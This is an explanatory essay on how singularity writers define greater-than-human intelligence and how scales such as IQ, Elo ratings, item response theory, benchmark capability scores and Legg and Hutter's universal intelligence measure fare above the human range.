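# What "greater-than-human intelligence" means in the idea of the technological singularity: measurement, speed and ability

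## What do writers on the singularity mean by greater-than-human intelligence?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when technology creates minds more intelligent than humans, after which change is too fast and too strange for people to foresee from past experience. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article and set out the idea at length ten years later. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken it up, some as a forecast and some as a target. The idea depends on comparing human minds with another kind of mind, and writers have not all made the same comparison.

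### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The argument behind the idea is older than the term "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

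In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a step that Good had left implicit. He pointed out that humans design the first such machine, so if it can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one of them, the design of machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines would set off the explosion even if it were hopeless at diplomacy.

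In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center that technology would soon create entities with "greater-than-human intelligence", causing a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected such a large change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world itself. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This argument is about speed, although later in the same essay he treated mere speed as the "weak" kind of superhumanity.

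He saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- AI, in the form of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between humans and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

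The superhuman mind need not be a machine or a single individual, which makes the threshold harder to place. Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If a person with a workstation counts as one mind, then such a mind had already passed the human level by 1993, at least on written tests. Vinge clearly did not think that the singularity had begun, but he gave no rule for telling an aided human from a superhuman.

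Vinge held that a singularity requires superhuman intelligence, however fast technology advances. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described a future that people might well call a golden age but that would not be a singularity. In it, computers become very powerful, but nobody manages to automate the design work needed to improve them further, so their performance levels off and no superhuman intelligence emerges.

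In that second passage, however, Vinge named the "intellectual runaway" as the essence of the singularity, instead of superhumanity. Superhumanity could arrive without a runaway if someone built a mind more intelligent than any human, but that mind could not design a better one. Vinge expected superhumanity to lead to a runaway, so he had no need to choose between them.

### Other uses of the word

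Chalmers sorted the uses of "singularity" into a loose, a core and a strict sense. In the loose sense, the word means any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences, whether or not a superhuman mind is involved. Von Neumann's remark fits this sense. The core sense, which Chalmers adopted, is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity at a finite date.

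Vinge does not fit neatly into any of these. Chalmers cites a classification by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who linked accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the intelligence explosion with Good, and a separate category, the "event horizon", with Vinge. The name suits Vinge's claim that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which they could no longer extrapolate.

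To illustrate the strict sense, suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Yudkowsky gave this version of the argument in 1996, eleven years after the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff first argued for such a "speed explosion". Chalmers added a 10% gain in intelligence with each generation. Ten generations are then complete about a day and a half before the end of the four years, when the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start and, if "10% more intelligent" has a meaning, about 2.6 times as intelligent. Both figures become infinite at four years.

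The infinity is physically impossible, as Chalmers acknowledged. Exponential growth would not produce one either, because an exponential curve has a finite height at any date. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that a true singularity requires hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. The report adds that in finite systems, friction typically bends such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. People still call any rapid take-off of AI a singularity.

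In the speed explosion, the designers start at human equivalence and only become faster. Chalmers stipulated that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, so there could be a singularity of speed without greater-than-human intelligence. His stipulation also allows an intelligence explosion among machines that never speed up.

### Which humans, at what, and by how much

Vinge wrote "greater-than-human" but did not specify which humans he meant, which activities the comparison covered, or how large the margin had to be. Others specified these. Chalmers used three labels: AI for artificial intelligence at or above the level of an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

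In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2025) use the same wording in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

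Genewein and colleagues use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts.

| Writer and term | Humans in the comparison | Activities that count | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
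| Bostrom, 1998: superintelligence | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Chalmers: AI | The average human | One overall measure | Equal or better |
| Chalmers: AI+ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | Any |
| Chalmers: AI++ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | At least the gap between that human and a mouse |
| Bostrom's 2014 book: superintelligence | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
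| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time or less |

Good's definition is the stricter one. To surpass all the activities of any person, a machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, and no human has ever been the best at everything. AI+ only has to beat the most intelligent person on an overall measure, and that person may be bad at chess. A system could therefore qualify as AI+ without meeting Good's definition. A system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but above expert level in none, would exceed any individual in breadth, and Genewein and colleagues remark that it would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence.

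Good's "all" also means that a single exception disqualifies a machine. One that outdid everyone at everything except telling when a friend is lying would fail his definition, though the exception would make no difference to his intelligence explosion. Bostrom's "virtually all" would include this machine, but it leaves unclear how many exceptions are too many, and whose interest makes a domain one "of interest". Both wordings exclude specialized systems. Bostrom's example was the chess program Deep Fritz, and Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, for the same reason. Chalmers needed no clause about breadth because he assumed, for simplicity, a measure that gives any system a single value for intelligence. Later in the paper, he considered how to do without such a measure.

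The choice between individuals and groups matters more than any of this. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count a company or the scientific community as a superintelligence. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one brain at many things. For example, he noted, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he allowed that a superintelligence might consist of many smaller minds, if it vastly outperformed every thinking system then in existence, including organisations. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used biological humanity as a whole as their point of comparison.

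Genewein and colleagues give the most specific definition. They compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years, about the effort of a whole specialised research field. An ASI must reliably do better than this group, and in a year or less. They chose an early date because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, which raises the human baseline over time. Without a fixed date, humans could in principle match an ASI at any task by first inventing an ASI and then giving it the task, which a team with ten years and the computers of 2010 could not do.

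They considered an even higher bar, at which a large group of humans could add nothing to what the system achieves alone. They set it aside, partly because people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might keep contributing far into the superhuman range.

The right threshold for greater-than-human intelligence depends on what the definition is for. Vinge's claim is about what happens when such intelligence "drives progress", and at present groups of people drive it. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine slightly better at chip design than the best of those engineers would not necessarily out-design all of them together. Good does not account for this in his inference, which compares the machine with any one person.

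The argument may still work if AI+ can be copied. Genewein and colleagues list lossless replication among the advantages of digital minds, since anyone with the hardware can duplicate a system's memories along with its code. One AI+ could soon become 400. Vinge's biological route lacks this advantage because nobody can copy an improved person. AI+ therefore looks like a plausible trigger for the runaway if it is software, while a single enhanced human at the same level would probably be just one more very good scientist.

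Machines may also meet the low bars years before the high ones. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked how long superintelligence would take to follow. The median answers gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. These are opinions from small samples, but they show that the respondents distinguished "human-level" from "superintelligent" machines.

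*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against measuring AI by human performance. It argues that systems that learn by self-play or large-scale search can surpass human performance without imitating it, and that tests tied to the human level confine attention to tasks people happen to do. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task instead. This may well be right as advice about benchmarks, but it cannot replace the comparison with humans in Vinge's definition, because he claims that something will outdo humans. The paper's own definition also includes that comparison, since it calls for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

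All these writers say how far a mind must exceed ours, but they mostly leave open in what way. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, compares to the ways a baker can improve, by making a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, by at least the margin between human and chimpanzee thought.

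## Can a scale of intelligence run past the human range?

When people say that a machine might think much better than a person, or that each generation of machines might be 10% more intelligent than the last, they assume a scale of intelligence that continues above the best human. Scales differ in what we can conclude from them, and in 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted them into types that are still in use. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as the finishing places in a race, where the winner may have led by a second or by an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also have meaning, so the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has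 a true zero, so four metres is twice two metres, and the ratio stays the same in feet.

The types of scale also differ in how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale's numbers can be replaced with any others in the same order. On an interval scale, only the zero and the unit can be changed, and on a ratio scale, only the unit.

AI+ requires only an ordering of intelligence, since the machine just has to rank above every human. AI++ requires at least an interval scale, because it compares the gap between the machine and the best human with the gap between that human and a mouse. Calling a machine "10% more intelligent" requires a ratio scale.

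In a scathing account of a talk by Chalmers, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had no measure of intelligence. He wrote that intelligence is hard to define and harder to measure, and that without a quantitative measure nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++. His objection seems right for AI++ but too strict for AI+. A chess club can agree on its best player without giving anyone a number. Similarly, a machine that did better than every human at everything people count as intellectual work would be AI+ on any sensible measure.

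### IQ and percentiles

The best-known scale of intelligence is IQ. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists calculated it for children as a real quotient, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. That method fails for adults, because a typical forty-year-old does not do twice as well as a typical twenty-year-old. Modern tests use ranks. The makers of a test give it to a large sample of people and find the share *p* of people of the same age who score below a given result. They then look up the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has the share *p* below it. By convention the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15:

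IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, of the score that beats a fraction *p* of people. Someone who outscores 84% of people is one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115. Higher scores quickly become rare.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
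| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6⅓ | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6⅔ | 1 in 76 billion |

On the normal curve, the highest-ranking of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and finding one person at 200 would take a population about nine times as large. Real tests stop at much lower scores. The fourth edition of the Wechsler scale for adults had a reference sample of 2,200 people and a top score of 160, which only one person in 32,000 would reach on the curve.

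For a machine that outscores everyone, *p* is 1 and the formula has no finite value, whether the machine barely beats the best human or is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. One could extend the scale by hand, assigning scores of 250 or 1,000 for more right answers, but those scores would not correspond to a rank in any population.

A person with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which some school tests use, the same two people would score 1,167 and 500. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) treats IQ as an interval scale, meaning a scale with equal steps, but even that may claim too much. The tests produce ranks, and the equal steps come from the decision to spread those ranks along a normal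 curve. A curve of another shape would keep everyone's rank but change the size of the steps.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, which is 424 standard deviations above the mean. He wrote that we would have no idea what it could do. We would not even know whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve intelligence test questions and do little else.

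Definitions of AI by percentile have the same ceiling. In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by the share of people they outperform. A "competent" system reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The top level, "superhuman", is for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Genewein and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the "competent" level and their definition of ASI on the top one, but with large groups of experts in place of individuals. This raises the ceiling, but a system slightly better than such a group and one vastly better are still both ASI. They defend coarse thresholds on the grounds that Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure provides an underlying continuum of intelligence, and it matters only that AGI and ASI are far apart on it. *What are AGI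 and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, has a similar ladder. It goes from typical professionals through experts to large collections of top experts combined, with "superintelligence" for anything beyond.

Such ladders can be used to decide whether a machine has passed humans, but not to describe what happens afterwards, which is the subject of every account of an intelligence explosion.

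### Scales without a human ceiling

Chess players have a scale that does not depend on where humans stop. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it to rate players by their results against one another. If A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of ½ per game. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Magnus Carlsen, the best player of recent years, has had a rating of about 2,840, and the strongest chess engines are rated about 3,640 on the lists for computer programs. With a gap of 800 points, Carlsen's expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or 1/101, per game, which is equivalent to two draws and 99 losses in 101 games.

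The scale can continue from there even if no human has a rating close to the engines'. A new program that scored 100 points out of every 101 against today's best engine would have a rating of about 4,440. The comparison with Carlsen is less certain than the formula suggests, because engines earn their ratings against other engines, humans earn theirs against other humans, and few games connect the two groups. An error in that connection would raise or lower all the engines' ratings together without changing the differences between them.

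Elo ratings form an interval scale. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. Differences are enough to define superintelligence in a model published at the end of 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this model, an AI is superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between humans thus serves as a unit for measuring ability above the human range. In chess, if the best players are rated 2,840 and a typical grandmaster 2,500, the unit is 340 points and an AI needs a rating of 2,840 + 680 = 3,520, which the strongest engines have passed. At tic-tac-toe the unit is zero, since any attentive adult plays as well as anyone can. Most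 professions have no ratings, so for them the definition relies on somebody's judgment of the gap.

Elo's method also needs opponents, and a physicist or a translator has none. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, replaces the opponent with a question. It places each test-taker's ability θ and each question's difficulty *b* on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Apart from the units and the factor *a*, this is Elo's formula. The scale has no built-in top, since stronger test-takers can face harder questions.

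Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of this to whole benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models. Any one benchmark covers a short stretch of the line, because weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%. But if some models have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark, their scores show how far apart the two lie, and one can go on from the hard one to a harder one. The researchers, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to

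score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The formula does not fix a zero or a unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a D of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which imply WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The ratio of the two capabilities is 1.7, but it depends on which benchmark is used as the zero. With a benchmark one unit harder, the values would be 0.60 and 1.65 and the ratio 2.75, so it does not follow that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4.

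The best models at each date improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, although the fit did not use dates.

Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. One can express it in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", but that does not establish which tasks a system two jumps above the best current model could do. Their fit includes only AI models, so the scale has no human level, and people would have to take the same benchmarks to be placed on it. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count double, even if every model's answers stayed the same. A single number also hides specialities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on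 one with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

The top of the scale is its least certain part. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and when scores are near 0%, benchmarks of very different difficulty produce almost the same results. The researchers therefore suspect that their fit exaggerates how hard the newest benchmarks are. If a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, its scores alone would give it no finite place on the scale, just as a machine above all humans has no IQ. Harder questions would solve this, but somebody has to write them and know the right answers. That is feasible where marking is easier than the task, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check, but much harder for legal advice or history. Some researchers rate chatbots by having people vote on which of two answers is better and turning the votes into Elo ratings.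 Once both answers are beyond what the voters can judge, those ratings probably show little more than which style people like.

Zhou and colleagues, a group around the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, wanted a scale on which a system's place does not depend on which other systems took the test. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions on each of them from 0 to "5 or above". A model's ability on one kind of demand is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Including every level-5 question 500 times would have lowered its average score below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

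The scales have some predictive value. For 15 models, the group trained a program to predict from the demand levels alone which questions a model would get right. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 84% of the time on average, and 75% of the time on benchmarks it had not trained on.

The group defined levels through the human population so that a level of one demand would be comparable with the same level of another. A question's level reflects how many people must be chosen at random to have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. That number is one at level 0, ten at level 1, and 100,000 at level 5. In practice, the group estimated levels roughly, partly from the shares of people who reach each stage of education. They intended the scale to have no upper limit, but this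 definition gives it one, because level 10 would require ten billion people, more than are alive. They considered making reasoning problems harder by adding steps, which has no human limit, but decided against it because a level of reasoning would then no longer be comparable with the same level of other demands.

They also intended a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Such a scale needs a true zero, where a question demands nothing. A question that nearly everyone can answer may still demand something. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, yet programmers spent decades getting computers to do it.

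### Explosions that depend on the scale

The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human needs. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score, C, predicts this fairly well, with a time horizon of about exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. The formula gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year in capability therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year. Time does have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice another. But the measure depends on how long humans take, so it can't be applied to a task that no human could ever finish.

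Chalmers saw this difficulty in his own argument for an intelligence explosion. He conceded that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm. Suppose humans score 10 and each generation of machines scores 10% more than the last. After 49 generations the machines score about 1,070, more than a hundred times the human score. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, humans score 1, the machines score about 3, and each generation adds the same amount, about 0.04.

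He answered by admitting only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. People have some sense of the distance between a mouse and a human, or between an average student and a brilliant one, but none of the distance between two minds far above their own. The explosion would take place among such minds, so his answer seems least helpful for the comparisons that matter most to the argument.

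A series of improvements might also never add up to AI++. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine surpasses its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers excluded such cases by requiring each machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed ratio, and by defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Enough steps would then reach AI++, but this reasoning requires a ratio scale, and whether real machines would keep improving by that ratio is an open question.

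Using a human gap as the unit does not avoid the problem. Chess strength could be measured in odds instead of Elo's logarithmic ratings, so that 400 more points means ten times the strength. A player at 2,840 is then 7 times as strong as a grandmaster at 2,500, which is a lead of 6. The AI Futures Project's bar is twice that lead above the stronger player, or 19 times the grandmaster's strength. That is about 3,010 in Elo points, whereas measuring the gap in Elo points puts the bar at 3,520. A program rated 3,200 would therefore be superintelligent at chess on the odds scale but not on the Elo scale, even though its game results are the same.

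A measure of intelligence with a maximum of 1 can be rescaled so that it goes to infinity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. Nobody there can be more intelligent than a player with an optimal strategy, however fast the computers become. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computation, so programs can only get closer to it. Suppose the optimal player has intelligence I = 1 and the best program at time *t* has I = *t*. The program's intelligence then rises steadily towards 1. If one measures intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, programs with I = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have values of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the value goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1.

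Hutter thought this was a mathematical singularity without a real explosion. He found the original scale more plausible because a program that scores 0.001 higher is only slightly more intelligent, and a perfect program is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, but not infinitely so. He added that a tiny lead near the top might still decide who survives or holds power, as split seconds decide races.

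The more natural scale probably depends on the use. If I is the share of landings that an autopilot completes safely, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of landings per crash, and passengers would much prefer 1,000 to 100. Item response theory similarly stretches the top of the range. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 90%, 99% and 99.9% put a model 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 100% puts it at infinity.

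A sudden change of pace does not depend on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found a bend in their trend in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Any smooth relabelling of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, so the pace would still nearly double. A gradual acceleration can depend on the scale, because taking logarithms may turn it into a straight line. It is less certain that this bend is real, since the same method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

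Chalmers also tried to do without a measure of intelligence. His argument needs a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also needs a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science, which a large enough increase in G will always raise. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G explodes unless something prevents it, and H rises with it. Pigliucci reported on the IEET website that Chalmers had given this answer at the talk, and complained that G, the capacities and the link between them were all "unspecified". The paper specifies them better, but "proportionate" still requires comparing ratios, and programming ability has neither a true zero nor an agreed unit. The argument would be safer if G were something like the speed of the fastest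 chip that a system can design, because calculations per second have both.

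## Does a mathematical definition of intelligence settle who is smarter?

An IQ score depends on a population and an Elo rating depends on opponents, but a measure could also score each mind by itself. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that they shared the idea of an individual trying to succeed in surroundings that he or she does not fully know. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

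An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that strategy wins 18% of rounds, while an agent that notices the bias and guesses two heads wins 81%.

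### The formula

Legg and Hutter add up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, and give simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), or upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means a sum over all computable environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. In the coin game, the prizes would have to shrink from round to round.
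- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself.

Each additional bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong. The weights are meant to favour agents that bet on simple patterns, even though such bets sometimes fail.

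The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore defined relative to a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs all the programs. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, giving them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On another reference machine, the lengths could be 3, 2 and 1 bits, which would reverse the weights.

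| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in environment 3 | Υ with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Υ with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

On the first machine, A scores ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.5 + ⅛ × 0.2 = 0.60 and is the more intelligent agent. On the second machine, B is the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

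Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of machine would matter little. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to K, and they expected it to be short for reasonable machines. An extra 100 bits are negligible in compressing a million-bit file. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the example, a difference of two bits was enough to change the winner.

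Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any agent a computer can run will score as close to the maximum as one likes on a suitably chosen reference machine. For an agent that does nothing, they construct a machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. This world gets nearly all the weight, so doing nothing scores close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

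They also called these machines unnatural, which is the obvious defence of the measure, since nobody would choose a programming language in which punishing all activity is one of the simplest things to describe. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, someone then has to choose the standard machine. The requirement may not even exclude the bad cases. Leike and Hutter estimate that a rigged machine that keeps an agent obedient until the expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

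Any comparison of agents over all environments needs weights. Without them, one agent could be called smarter than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is ever smarter than another in this sense. If two agents ever act differently, there is a computable environment that leads them to the point where they differ and from then on rewards only the first, and another that rewards only the second. The formula can therefore be used to rank agents only after someone has decided which environments matter most.

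In practice, the ranking is probably reliable for very unequal agents. A program that learns should score higher than one that acts at random on any machine people would actually use. The ranking is much less reliable for two agents with different strengths, such as A and B, or humans and AI systems.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and success in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who shares that view can still accept Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition but not their formula, because the phrase "a wide range of environments" does not specify how much weight each environment should get.

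Legg and Hutter had a better answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate Υ. Υ can only be approximated, because no program can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. But the definition of randomness has a similar problem. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, which no finite set of tests can establish. If they defined it as a sequence that passes some fixed set of tests, anyone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should improve the tests and leave the definition alone.

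### AIXI and the ceiling

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible Υ, which he called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It weights these programs by length, so that a program one bit longer counts half as much. It then calculates the weighted average reward that each possible course of action would bring across these programs, and takes the first step of the best one. In the coin game, a long run of heads would leave most of the weight on programs with biased coins, and AIXI would guess two heads.

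No computer can run AIXI, because K is uncomputable. Even if K were computable, searching through all possible futures would take far too long.

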